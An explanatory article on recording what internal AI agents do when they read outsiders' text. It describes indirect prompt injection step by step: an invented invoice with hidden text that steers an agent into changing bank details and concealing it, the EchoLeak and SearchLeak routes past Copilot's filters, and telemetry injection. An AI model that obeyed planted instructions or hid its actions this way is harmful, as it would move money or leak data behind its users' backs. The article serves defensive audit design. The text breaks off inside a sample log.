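# Audit trails for internal AI agents that process untrusted inputs

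## Agents, prompt injection and audit trails: the background

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task by calling tools in a loop, reading each result before choosing the next step. Companies connect such agents to their mail, documents, support tickets and business systems. An *internal agent* is one that only an organisation's own staff or systems can start and assign tasks to. Outsiders with no authority to instruct the agent still write many of the emails, invoices and tickets it reads. What they write is *untrusted input*, and it can redirect the agent much as an instruction from its user would.

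An organisation that suspects this has happened needs to find out what the agent did, whether its permissions covered the action, and what triggered it. It can use an *audit trail*, which is a protected, time-ordered record from which a third party can establish who did what, when and under whose authority.

### How an agent runs

On its own a language model takes in text and produces text. The rest is the work of the *harness*, the code around the model that assembles its prompt, runs its tool calls and manages its history and memory. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent, and an agent that handles invoices runs on the same pattern:

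1. The harness assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools with the parameters each one takes, and the user's request.
2. The model generates a reply. This is either a final message to the user or a *tool call*, which names a tool and fills in its parameters.
3. If the reply is a tool call, the harness executes it. The model never touches the file or the database itself.
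4. The harness appends the call and its result to the prompt and sends the whole thing back to the model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model writes a final message.

Codex resends the full history at every step, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A document that enters at the second step is still part of the model's input at the twentieth, and it can influence any call in between. One request from a user can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt eventually nears the limit of what the model can process at once (its *context window*). Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. From then on the model works from this list instead of the text that the tools had returned, which makes it harder to find out later what the model had read.

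Even before compaction, a copy of what the harness sent differs slightly from what the model received. The harness sends OpenAI's server a structured list of items, and the server arranges them into the final prompt.

Every action an agent takes passes through the harness. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the harness as a natural place for logging and enforcement (in its 2026 brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*). The harness can also cause an agent to fail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which calls this code "scaffolding", gives the example of a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because the scaffolding did not pass on all the error messages.

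### Indirect prompt injection

Anyone who can get text in front of an agent can try to instruct it. In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. (In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the system as a user.) The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an unknown sender's email containing hidden text that tells an email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. Ezell and colleagues note that security testers have used an email in this way to extract data through Microsoft 365 Copilot.

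SQL injection, a fault that looks similar to prompt injection, has affected software for nearly thirty years. SQL is the language applications use to query databases. A carelessly built application pastes whatever a visitor types into a web form straight into an SQL query, so a visitor who types SQL can get the database to run it. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, its technical director for platforms research, disputes many security engineers' assumption that prompt injection is the same fault with a new target.

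His argument depends on why SQL injection can be prevented. With a *parameterised query*, the application sends the database its command and the visitor's text separately, and the engine can never interpret the text as a command. This works because a database engine executes commands but only stores or compares data. A language model has no equivalent distinction. It predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's document. Suppose a recruiter's system uses a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The model receives two passages that look like instructions, and no boundary inside the prompt makes it follow one and ignore the other.

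Developers do try to separate instructions from data. The interface that Codex uses assigns roles to items in the initial prompt, ranking system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages. Other developers train models to prefer instructions over instruction-like text in data, mark off the data with special formatting, or run detectors over incoming content. David C regards all of these as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that lacks it, though they can make an attack less likely to work. He is more critical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways. He sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigated SQL injection, and adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

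He is reasoning from how models work, without measurements, and he hedges the claim accordingly. The claim is also about the model, not the whole system around it. CaMeL, a design the Frontier Model Forum describes, turns the user's request into code in a restricted language. An interpreter runs that code and tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can enforce security rules whatever the data contains. This guarantee comes from ordinary software outside the model, so it is compatible with David C's claim, and he recommends safeguards of this sort.

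If some injections will get through, an organisation needs records that let it find them afterwards. David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. He expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls are worth watching as an early sign of one.

### The confused deputy

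David C proposes replacing the SQL comparison with an older one. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after a problem Hardy (1988) described in *The Confused Deputy* from his experience at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that translates source code) in a directory named SYSX. The compiler collected usage statistics in a file there, so the operators gave it permission to write to files in that directory. The company's billing records were also in SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file entered that. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

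Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler's debugging-output code was correct when written and became wrong only later, when someone granted the licence. He concluded that the compiler ran on authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence from its operators, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given write. Tymshare patched the system so that a program could choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, which are tokens that both identify a file and permit writing to it. The user hands the program a token for the file, so the program cannot be tricked into using its own permission on a file that someone else has merely named.

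An agent with its own system permissions is in the same position as the compiler. A programmer can find each place where a compiler opens a file and decide whose authority applies, but an agent's model chooses the tool and parameters afresh at each step, based on a prompt that the attacker may have helped to write. This is why David C holds that designers can fix the classical confused deputy problem but can only limit the damage from the agent version. He repeats a rule of thumb from a public exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level.

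In Hardy's story, a log of permission checks at Tymshare would have shown an authorised program making a permitted write, even though the file name came from an irregular source.

### An invented example: the accounts-payable assistant

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A company has given its six-person accounts-payable team an AI agent that helps process suppliers' invoices. Team members open it from the finance system with their staff logins. Nobody outside the team can start it or send it a message.

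The assistant has three tools. *Read invoice* opens a file from the shared invoice mailbox and returns its text. *Look up vendor* returns a supplier's record, including the bank account the company pays. *Update vendor's bank details* overwrites that bank account in the record. The assistant uses these tools through its own service account, an identity that belongs to the software rather than to a member of staff. The service account can open any invoice in the mailbox and can read and change any supplier's record. It cannot approve an invoice or make a payment, but the weekly payment run sends money to whatever bank account is in the supplier's record. Company procedure requires a clerk to phone the supplier before asking for a change of bank details, but the harness does not check that the call was made.

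A PDF invoice arrives from a regular supplier and looks on screen like the earlier ones. But the foot of the page contains a paragraph addressed to AI systems, in white type on a white background. It says the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number, and tells the AI to update the supplier's record before doing anything else and not to mention the change in its reply.

A clerk asks the assistant to check the invoice against the supplier's record and report whether it is ready for approval. The model calls *read invoice*, and the tool returns the visible and hidden text as one block. The model calls *look up vendor*, then *update vendor's bank details* with the new account number. The service account has permission to make that change, so the harness executes the call and the finance system accepts it. The model replies that the invoice matches the supplier's record and is ready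 for approval.

### Four kinds of record

A run like this one leaves records in several places, and people tend to call all of them logs. *Reviewing Code for Logging Issues*, an archived guide for code reviewers from the software security foundation OWASP, defines logging as recording who did what and when, "like an audit trail", but also uses the word for the messages that programmers leave in their code during development. These two kinds of record serve different enough purposes to need separate names.

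A **debug log** is for the programmers who maintain the system. It holds whatever they thought would help them find a fault, for instance a line noting that the update tool ran and returned no error. It has to prove nothing to anyone else, and they may thin it out, overwrite it or switch it off. As OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* points out, such lines usually lack context, such as where in the program the call came from. (OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides common formats and tools for monitoring software.)

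A **trace** supplies that context. It is a linked record of the steps of one run, used by the engineers responsible for performance and reliability. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes a trace as made up of *spans*, each covering one unit of work with start and end times. All the spans of a run share one identifier, and each span except the first also carries its parent's identifier, so an engineer can rebuild the path of a request across several systems. For the invented run, a trace would show three tool calls in order and how long each took.

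Engineers use traces to learn how a system behaves in general, and a fraction of the runs is enough for that. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* notes that high-volume systems commonly keep 1% of their traces or fewer. Some systems choose which runs to keep at random as each run begins. Others wait until a run ends and keep those with errors or long delays. Neither method suits an investigator of prompt injection. The run that changed the supplier's bank account finished at normal speed and without an error, so a filter for errors and delays could discard it. The same guide advises against sampling where regulation forbids dropping data, and also where a system produces only tens of small traces a second or fewer. An agent used by a finance team of six produces far fewer than that, and for most internal agents the volume of runs is a weak reason to keep only a sample.

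The **security event log** is for the people who watch for attacks, and it has to contain enough for them to notice an intrusion and respond to it. The University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, Logging Practices for Application Developers* takes its definition of a security event from an internet standards document: "An occurrence in a system that is relevant to the security of the system." Every operating system, application and network device produces events, so the Government of Canada's *Event Logging Guidance* calls for organisations to find a balance and set a baseline. In practice, this means leaving out events that nobody expects to need for detection. Joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate developed with agencies in the United States and other countries calls for security event logs to be protected against tampering, as audit trails are. The finance team's run involved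 no failed login and no refused call, so it appears in the security event log only if someone decided beforehand that a change of bank details counts as an event.

An **audit trail** is for readers who did not build or operate the system and have no reason to take its operators' word, such as auditors, investigators and perhaps a court. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, therefore requires a trail that is "independently verifiable". NIST's *audit trail*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, collects several definitions that differ in ways that matter for agents. The shortest covers who accessed a system and what operations they performed. For the invented run, such a record would show only that the assistant's service account changed a supplier's bank details, which is true but unhelpful. A fuller definition requires a record sufficient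 to reconstruct the events around an operation "from inception to results". The change of bank details began with the clerk's request and the text of the invoice, so a record that omits both would not meet this definition.

An audit trail must record every event within its scope, not just a sample. It should include refused actions as well as successful ones, since ATIS's *audit trail*, an entry in a telecommunications glossary, covers both attempted and completed accesses. Someone still has to decide the scope, and OWASP's *Logging Cheat Sheet* warns against logging too much as well as too little. It also notes that audit trails and security event logs usually serve different purposes and should often be kept separate. One practical reason to separate them is that they can need different storage. ApeiroRA, a reference architecture for cloud systems, lets operators send monitoring data to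 any supported store but recommends write-once storage for audit logs, so that nobody can alter an entry later.

The harness can generate all four records from the same events, and the file format does little to distinguish them. Traces can serve as an audit trail if a company keeps every trace, protects the traces from alteration, and ties each step to a person, a permission and the content the model had read.

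## Why internal use does not keep hostile text out

An agent is internal if only the organisation's own staff or systems can start it and assign it tasks. Outsiders may still have written the emails, files and records it reads. The hypothetical accounts-payable assistant is fully internal, yet suppliers write nearly everything in the mailbox it reads.

Whether an agent is internal depends on who assigns its task, not who starts it. Suppose a monitoring system starts an agent to find the fault whenever a website returns too many errors. An outsider can cause errors on purpose and so choose when the agent runs, but the agent is still internal because the company wrote its task. Now suppose the company's ticketing software starts an agent and gives it a customer's support ticket as its task. That agent is not internal, because the customer decides what it is to do.

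Keeping outsiders away from the controls is worth doing. It stops them from typing instructions to the agent directly, and it gives every run a known starter. It does not follow that hostile text cannot reach the agent:

1. Outsiders can place text in sources that internal agents read.
2. Language models still sometimes follow instructions in such text.
3. Internal agents hold permissions and data worth abusing.
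4. So restricting an agent to staff does not remove the risk of prompt injection.

The argument does not establish how large the risk is. A company can also make the conclusion inapplicable to a particular agent by making one of the premises false. Most objections to the argument are claims that some ordinary safeguard has already done this.

### EchoLeak: one email to a staff-only assistant

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to steal a company's confidential data by sending one email to an employee. The attack, called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in Microsoft's office software that can search its user's mail and files. Only signed-in employees can ask it questions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack step by step, drawing on Aim's disclosure.

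In one reported attack on Copilot, the attacker has no login and can only send email. The attacker emails an employee instructions for Copilot, worded as ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asks Copilot about an internal matter, Copilot retrieves the email along with the relevant files, and the model follows the instructions. It takes the most sensitive details it can see and writes them into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program loads images automatically, so it requests that address, and the attacker reads the stolen details in the request. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee never has to click on anything, although the employee does have to use Copilot in a way that makes it retrieve the email.

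Microsoft had three defences in the way, and each had a gap:

- A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions. It missed the email, which read like a request to its human recipient.
- A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link and missed a variant that puts the address at the foot of the text.
- A content security policy, which is a list of the sites a page may load material from, blocked images from unknown servers. The researchers went through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the list and would fetch any address it received.

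The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it. The employee would have seen an answer with what looked like a broken image, and nothing linking it to an outside email.

Aim reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and both disclosed it publicly in June. Microsoft said that customers did not need to do anything and that it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

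Microsoft could close each of these gaps with a better filter or a shorter list. The design that made the attack possible is harder to change, because an assistant that searches a person's mail has to put strangers' messages next to company files. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating the two in the prompt by putting tags around external text and telling the assistant never to obey it. David C counts such tags among the measures that can only make an attack less likely.

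### How outsiders' text gets in

Email is one route among several:

- **Mail.** Anyone who knows or guesses an employee's address can use it.
- **Support and fault tickets.** Customers write the descriptions, and the agent has to read them to do its job.
- **Invoices and other business documents.** The text an agent extracts from a file can include words that no human reader sees, as in the invented invoice.
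- **Shared documents.** Clients, contractors and partners often have permission to edit them, and staff copy outside material into them.
- **Web pages.** The site's owner controls the page, and so in part does anyone who can post a review or comment there.
- **Another agent's output.** It may repeat or paraphrase whatever that agent has read.
- **Telemetry.** Logs, metrics and traces often include values that came from visitors to a website.

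Telemetry is the least obvious of these sources of hostile text, because the company's own software writes every line. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested attacks through telemetry on agents that diagnose faults in IT systems and then propose or carry out a repair. The attacker in their study has no special access and knows only what the public website reveals about the system.

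Researchers ran one attack against a test version of a social network. The attacker sends a request to follow a nonexistent user, whose "name" is a sentence that blames the site's errors on an outdated server program and recommends an upgrade from a source the attacker controls. The site rejects the request and logs the failure, including the "name". Many such requests also push the error count over the alert limit, which was 100 errors in a minute in the tests, and the alert starts the agent. The agent reads the metrics, then the logs, and adopts the planted explanation as its diagnosis. In this run, the agent also looked up the exact version of the server program and added it to its report. That accurate detail would have made the false diagnosis more convincing to an engineer reviewing it.

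In 180 trials across three test applications, two agent designs and two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1), the agents proposed the attacker's repair 90% of the time on average. Newer models have long since replaced these two, so the figure is not a guide to present rates. The study also counted an attack as successful once the agent proposed the repair, whether or not anyone would have approved it. The study is still relevant because the route it demonstrated exists wherever software logs what visitors type. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites the study as an example of how each additional data source gives attackers another way in. A company opens the same route when it has an agent review its logs, including its audit trail.

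Background checks, the threat of dismissal, and a name attached to each run of the agent may deter employees from attacking it, but these measures protect only against dishonest users. The employee in EchoLeak only asks a question, and the clerk in the invented example only asks for an invoice check. Vetting them could not have predicted or prevented either attack, because the hostile text came from someone the company never vetted.

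A company can lower the risk by limiting the agent to chosen sources, such as its own document store, a mailbox for known suppliers and a short list of websites. Each source it leaves out is one fewer that an attacker can use. But companies usually select sources by location or sender, and the location of a text does not establish who wrote it. Server logs, for example, are stored on the company's own systems but can contain text that outsiders sent in requests.

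Pasquini and colleagues curate telemetry more strictly with a defence called AIOpsShield. It first sends harmless marker text through every input of the application and searches the telemetry for it, to find the fields that outsiders can fill. It then replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels, such as "User#12", before the agent reads them. When they reran their attacks with the shield in place, none succeeded, though text could still get through an input that the setup had missed. The method suits telemetry because an agent can diagnose most faults without knowing what the visitor typed. It does not suit agents that process invoices and emails, because they have to read the outsider's text.

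### How often models follow injected text

Developers now publish measurements of this. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the report on the model's testing released with it in July 2026, covers three kinds of work. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking, which means it reasons in writing before it acts.

| Kind of work | Size of test | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Scenarios breached at least once | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached, with safeguards |
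|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In the coding and computer tests, the attacker was an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan that learns from its earlier attempts. Professional testers wrote the browser attacks, and Anthropic selected only environments where the model was certain to see them. Anthropic describes the conditions as generous to the attacker, who could practise on the test scenarios and try many times. A real attacker seldom knows how a company has set up its agent and risks discovery with each attempt.

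The percentages are low, but they are averages across scenarios with different results. In the computer tests, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The attacker succeeded about once in every 13 tries in that scenario and never in the others. A company does not know in advance whether its own combination of tools, prompts and documents resembles the vulnerable scenario.

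Some models are also much more vulnerable than Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models and those of other developers on a separate benchmark built from attacks submitted to a competition. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, against Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5%, and against the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 20.0% (Sol), 30.4% (Terra) and 43.9% (Luna). With a single attempt, the attacker succeeded against Sol in 3.1% of cases. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, since it ran the tests and its own model did best.

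TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, direct attacks on Sol, typed into the chat by an automated attacker, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Attacks hidden in content that an agent processed succeeded in 3.77% of cases for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Hidden attacks, the kind that matter for an internal agent, therefore succeeded around 75 times as often against Sol as direct ones. OpenAI's tests rank the three models in the reverse order of Anthropic's benchmark. An injection rate describes a model in a particular test, so a buyer cannot use it to predict how often attacks would succeed through an invoice mailbox.

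The same model can appear immune to attacks in one setting and be vulnerable in another. VentureBeat compared results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and has since replaced. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

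Without safeguards, Opus 5 followed 3.70% of the browser attacks, down from 31.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The Decoder's headline was *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but the article also cited OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. Not every recent Anthropic model is as resistant. Mythos 5 followed 29.7% of the same attacks without safeguards.

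Anthropic's strongest safeguards produced the zero in the last row of the table. They check both what comes in from tools and the actions the model tries to take. This result is the best evidence that filters catch attacks. The same safeguards cut the attack success rate against Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero, so a system can block attacks even when the model itself is vulnerable. Earlier filters did much less. In Anthropic's tests of its browser extension, an older set of safeguards lowered the success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, and an improved set lowered it to 1.4%.

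Even if the 129 scenarios were a fair sample of real deployments, zero breaches is compatible with a true breach rate of up to about 2%. The result also comes from Anthropic's own browser products. A company that builds its own harness around the same model relies on its own filters, which may be no better than the ones EchoLeak bypassed.

A more serious weakness of filters is that they can miss text that does not look like an attack. Pasquini and colleagues tried ten standard injection phrases, like "ignore your instructions", on the agent and application where their method had worked best. None succeeded, and in about half the runs the agent recognised an attack and proposed countermeasures. The planted repair advice, which looked like a fact about the fault, consistently got past three specialised detectors, including products from Microsoft and Meta.

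An attacker could take the same approach with the invented invoice. Its hidden paragraph is addressed to AI systems and includes a request for secrecy, which a good filter might catch. A visible line reading "Our bank details have changed, please update your records" would be harder to catch, because honest suppliers write exactly that. The wording alone can't show whether the notice is genuine. The clerk can find out by phoning the supplier, but nothing in the invented system makes the agent wait for that call.

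### What an internal agent can reach

Staff-only agents tend to be more useful the more they can access, and limiting them to staff can make wide access feel safe. Copilot reads whatever its user can read. The IT agents in the telemetry study could run commands on servers. The invented assistant can change any supplier's bank account, although its task that day was to check one invoice.

Blocking the ways data can leave is sensible and stops simple attacks, but it can fail. Some companies accept that hostile text will reach their agents and rely on this measure. They give the agent no email tool and block network connections to unknown servers, so that an attacker who gets the model to collect secrets cannot receive them. In EchoLeak, Copilot could not send email and the browser refused unknown servers, but displaying Copilot's answer sent the data out through a Microsoft service that the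 browser's security policy trusted.

The same kind of leak was possible a year later. *SearchLeak* (June 2026), from Varonis, the security vendor that found the flaw, describes an attack on Copilot's search function for businesses. A link to the search page can include a search query, and Copilot treated the query as instructions. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a link to a genuine Microsoft address and send it to an employee. If the employee clicked it once, Copilot followed the instructions under the employee's login. In the demonstration, it searched the employee's mailbox and put an email's subject line, which contained a security code, into the address of an image.

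Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into plain text, but only once the answer was complete. By then the browser, which displayed the answer as it arrived, had already requested the image. The content security policy permitted requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search then used its own servers to fetch the attacker's address, which contained the stolen text. According to Varonis, the attack could reach emails, meeting notes and any indexed file the employee had permission to open.

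Microsoft has fixed the flaw. It rated the severity as critical, but the numerical scores were lower, at 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

SearchLeak is related to indirect prompt injection, but the instructions arrived as the user's own query rather than in content that Copilot read. It challenges the description of Copilot as "internal" more directly than EchoLeak does. The employee's click started the run, but an outsider had written the task, so Copilot did not meet the definition of an internal agent during that run. The login check worked as intended and recorded a legitimate employee.

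Blocking outbound data also does not stop attacks that work without sending data out. When the invented assistant changes a supplier's bank details, no data leaves the company, but the money does a few days later in the ordinary payment run, which nobody would think of blocking. Similarly, in the telemetry attack, the agent itself installs the unsafe software, which the attacker then uses to get in.

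### Demonstrations and real attacks

A sceptic could accept every technical point so far and still doubt that these attacks have harmed anyone, and so argue that companies are spending money on a threat that exists mainly in conference papers. Researchers found and reported both Copilot flaws, and the telemetry study took place on a test bed. Reddy and Gujral write that before EchoLeak most people considered such attacks theoretical, with no confirmed breach, and EchoLeak became public only after Microsoft had fixed it.

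The objection is correct that these cases don't show how often attackers try to steer internal agents or how often they succeed, so a company cannot use them to estimate its expected loss. They do show that the attack worked on a product in everyday use. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by the middle of 2024, and an ordinary criminal would have had everything needed to carry out the attack.

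The absence of known victims is also weaker evidence here than it would be for most crimes. EchoLeak would have left a broken image, an answer that omitted the email behind it, and a request to a Microsoft service. An employee who received a useful answer would have had no reason to report anything. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of office tasks in which agents often produced correct work but also took an unauthorised action along the way, so a good result does not show that the agent did only what it was allowed to do. To find a past case, an investigator would need a record of which emails Copilot had retrieved for each answer and which addresses the answer contained, so a finding of no exploitation is only as reliable as the records searched.

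### Three agents that test the definition

An internal agent that answers employees' questions about leave and expenses has almost no exposure to hostile text if it reads only a staff handbook edited by two people in the personnel department. It is protected from indirect injection because those two people, who have authority over its answers, write every word of the handbook. This protection does not depend on the agent being internal. If the company opened it to the public, strangers could type instructions to it, but the handbook would be as safe to read as before. The protection lapses if one of the editors pastes in an insurer's leaflet or an attacker takes over one of their accounts.

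An agent that answers questions from a company wiki can receive untrusted input even if only staff can edit the wiki. Staff paste in customers' emails, suppliers' instructions and answers from web forums. The wiki's history shows an employee's name beside each change, but the pasted text was written by outsiders who have no authority to instruct the agent. Some text that staff write themselves is also untrusted. For example, a salesperson may edit the wiki but has no authority over the finance team's agent, so a sentence they write telling that agent to approve certain expenses is untrusted input.

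An agent that receives text only from another agent can still receive hostile text. Suppose one agent reads customer mail and writes summaries, and a second agent turns the summaries into entries in the order system. Only the first agent can start the second, and no outsider's message reaches the second directly. But a summary can carry an instruction from a customer's email, reworded and without the sender's address, so the second agent's input is as untrusted as the mail. Adding stages does not remove the problem. Shah and Kathrotia cite controlled tests in which deliberately planted faults spread further as chains of agents grew longer.

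A company can protect the second agent by restricting what the first may pass to it. If the harness accepts only a product number from the catalogue, a quantity and a date, a customer could still cause a wrong quantity but could not give the second agent instructions.

### Grading agents by their inputs and permissions

An agent's injection risk depends mainly on who can write the text it reads and on what it can do. The risk is high when anyone can write that text and the agent has powerful tools, but limiting either factor can keep it low. For example, an attacker gains little from an agent that reads strangers' mail but can only sort it into folders, or from a powerful agent whose inputs come from two trusted people.

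| Agent | Who can write what it reads | What it can do | Change that would lower the risk most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook agent | Two named editors | Answer staff questions | Keep pasted outside text out of the handbook |
| Wiki agent | All staff, and outsiders whose words staff paste in | Answer staff questions | Give it no access to anything confidential |
| Copilot before the EchoLeak fix | Anyone who can email an employee | Read all that the employee can read, and show answers that load images | Stop answers from loading anything from outside |
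| IT-operations agent | Anyone who can use the public website | Run commands on servers | Replace the values that visitors typed with neutral labels |
| Accounts-payable assistant (invented) | Anyone who can get an invoice into the mailbox | Change any supplier's bank account | Hold each change until a second person has phoned the supplier |

It is safest to include in the second column everyone whose words can reach the agent by any path, including through other agents and, if the agent keeps a memory, through earlier runs. The third column should include only limits that software enforces. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the rule files that developers write for coding agents, in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness and so served only as advice to the model. The invented company's rule about phoning the supplier is also only advice, so the assistant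 can change any bank account at any time.

A grade also goes out of date. Hardy's compiler was safe until an operator gave it permission to write to one more directory, and a change to an agent can be just as easy to miss. If someone connects the handbook agent to a shared mailbox so that it can answer policy questions by email, anyone with the address can write text that it reads, where before only two people could. Its users will still all be staff, and the company's inventory will still list it as internal.

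## What the record of an agent's run must contain

When a company suspects that hostile text has steered one of its agents, it can investigate using only what it recorded during the run. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies that deploy agents to keep audit logs that support incident investigation "where appropriate", but its brief does not list what the logs should contain. A company can decide what to record by considering the questions an investigator would ask.

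| Question | What to record | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| What was the agent asked? | The request word for word, its sender, its time and how it arrived | Whether an action belonged to the task |
| What did it read? | Every document, message, tool result and saved memory in the prompt, with version and a stored copy or fingerprint | Whether hostile text was present, and which other runs read the same text |
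| What did it do? | Every tool call with its arguments, including refused calls, and every message to the user | What the agent changed or disclosed, and what it tried to do |
| Under whose authority? | The person it worked for, the account it used, the authorization decision and any approval | Whether the action was permitted, and who answers for it |
| In what configuration? | Versions of the model, system prompt, tool definitions, guardrails and harness | Whether a later fix addresses the setup that failed |
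| With what result? | What each tool returned, the values before and after a change, and how the run ended | Whether the action took effect, and what to reverse |

A record of a run is *sufficient* if someone with no access to the running agent can answer all six questions from it. The answers often matter only in combination. In the invented accounts-payable run, a request to check an invoice and a change to a supplier's bank details are each ordinary. An investigator has to compare them to see the problem, which is that the clerk never asked for a change.

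The questions leave out why the model acted as it did, because no log can supply that. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a trade-press checklist for heads of corporate security, nevertheless includes "how the model made its decision". Some models write out reasoning before they act, and the harness can save this text if the provider returns it. But an injected instruction can shape the reasoning just as it can shape the model's other output. The text is worth keeping as a lead, as long as nobody treats it as an explanation.

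### One run, event by event

Every tool call passes through the harness, so the harness is the best place to write the entries. Some companies record at a *gateway* instead, a server that forwards requests to the model. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, points out that a gateway misses whatever happens inside the application, such as local searches and tool work. (Wang writes for TrueFoundry, a company that offers both a gateway and a harness.)

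The *start* entry records who or what started the run, the verbatim request, and a run number that every later entry repeats. It should also record how the request arrived. In the SearchLeak attack on Copilot, an outsider wrote the query and put it in a link, but the login belonged to an employee. A record of only the login and the query would make it look as if the employee had typed it.

The next entry records *prompt assembly*, in which the harness combines the system prompt, tool list, saved memories and request. It lists these parts in order, each with its version. Later entries need to record only what is new, plus a reference to the rest. After a compaction, the harness should also record the shorter history that replaced the old one. If part of the new history is encrypted, as with Codex, the company can only keep the encrypted item and record that the compaction took place.

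If the agent searches a document store, the *retrieval* entry holds the search query and each document returned. Along with each document's identifier, the entry needs its version or a copy of its text. A wiki page keeps its address when someone edits it, so an investigator who opens the page a month later may find the hostile sentence gone. The entry should also mark any document that the search returned but the harness left out of the prompt, since the model never read it.

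The *model call* entry records which model answered, the settings, the complete output and why the output stopped. The stop reason can matter because a model that reached its length limit may have left a task half done without any error.

When the model's output contains a tool request, the harness writes a *tool call* entry with the tool's name and the arguments as the model generated them. If the harness then fills in a default value or corrects a date, the entry must include both the original and the changed arguments. Otherwise an investigator could blame the model for a value that ordinary code supplied.

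The record must next show the *policy decision*, in which software outside the model allows or refuses the call. The timing of the decision is as important as its content. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format for agents. Its first version did not require a decision to be recorded before the action, so a company could comply and still have no evidence that any check happened in time to stop anything. The second version adds a field that shows whether the harness or another component wrote the entry before, during or after the action.

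Some calls wait for a *human approval*. The entry should contain the approver's name, their answer and what they saw on screen. If the screen showed only "Update supplier record?", a clerk who clicked "yes" did not approve a particular account number. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users may click through such requests passively, which creates an illusion of oversight. A reviewer can look for passive approval if the log records both when each request appeared and when it was answered, since forty approvals at two seconds each are weak evidence that anyone read the requests.

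The *tool result* is the outcome of one step and the input to the next, so the log must contain what the tool returned as well as its status. A timeout status, for example, shows only that the harness stopped waiting for the finance system, not whether the change went through. The finance system's number for the change, or the absence of one in that system's own log, shows whether it did.

An agent with a lasting memory may also save text for later runs. The *memory write* entry should hold the saved text and identify the run it came from, and the *prompt assembly* entry of any later run that loads the text should list it. The Frontier Model Forum describes how an agent can act on a false premise in its memory long after the original source is gone. Without these two entries, someone investigating the later run would find the false premise but couldn't trace where it came from.

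In a *hand-over*, one agent gives work to another. The entry records the receiving agent, the exact task and the new run's number. The new run's start entry should refer back to the first run. Sharif requires such a reference when an agent splits into parallel runs, but the list of hand-over fields doesn't include one.

Finally, the *end* entry gives the final message, the reason the run stopped and the number of entries. An agent that crashes can't write this entry, so under the draft a monitoring system should add a closing entry that gives crash recovery as its cause. This lets a reader tell a crash from a normal finish.

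### A sample log

The invented accounts-payable run produces twelve entries if the harness records each policy decision in the entry for the tool call. Five of them follow, simplified.

```
entry: 1            event: start
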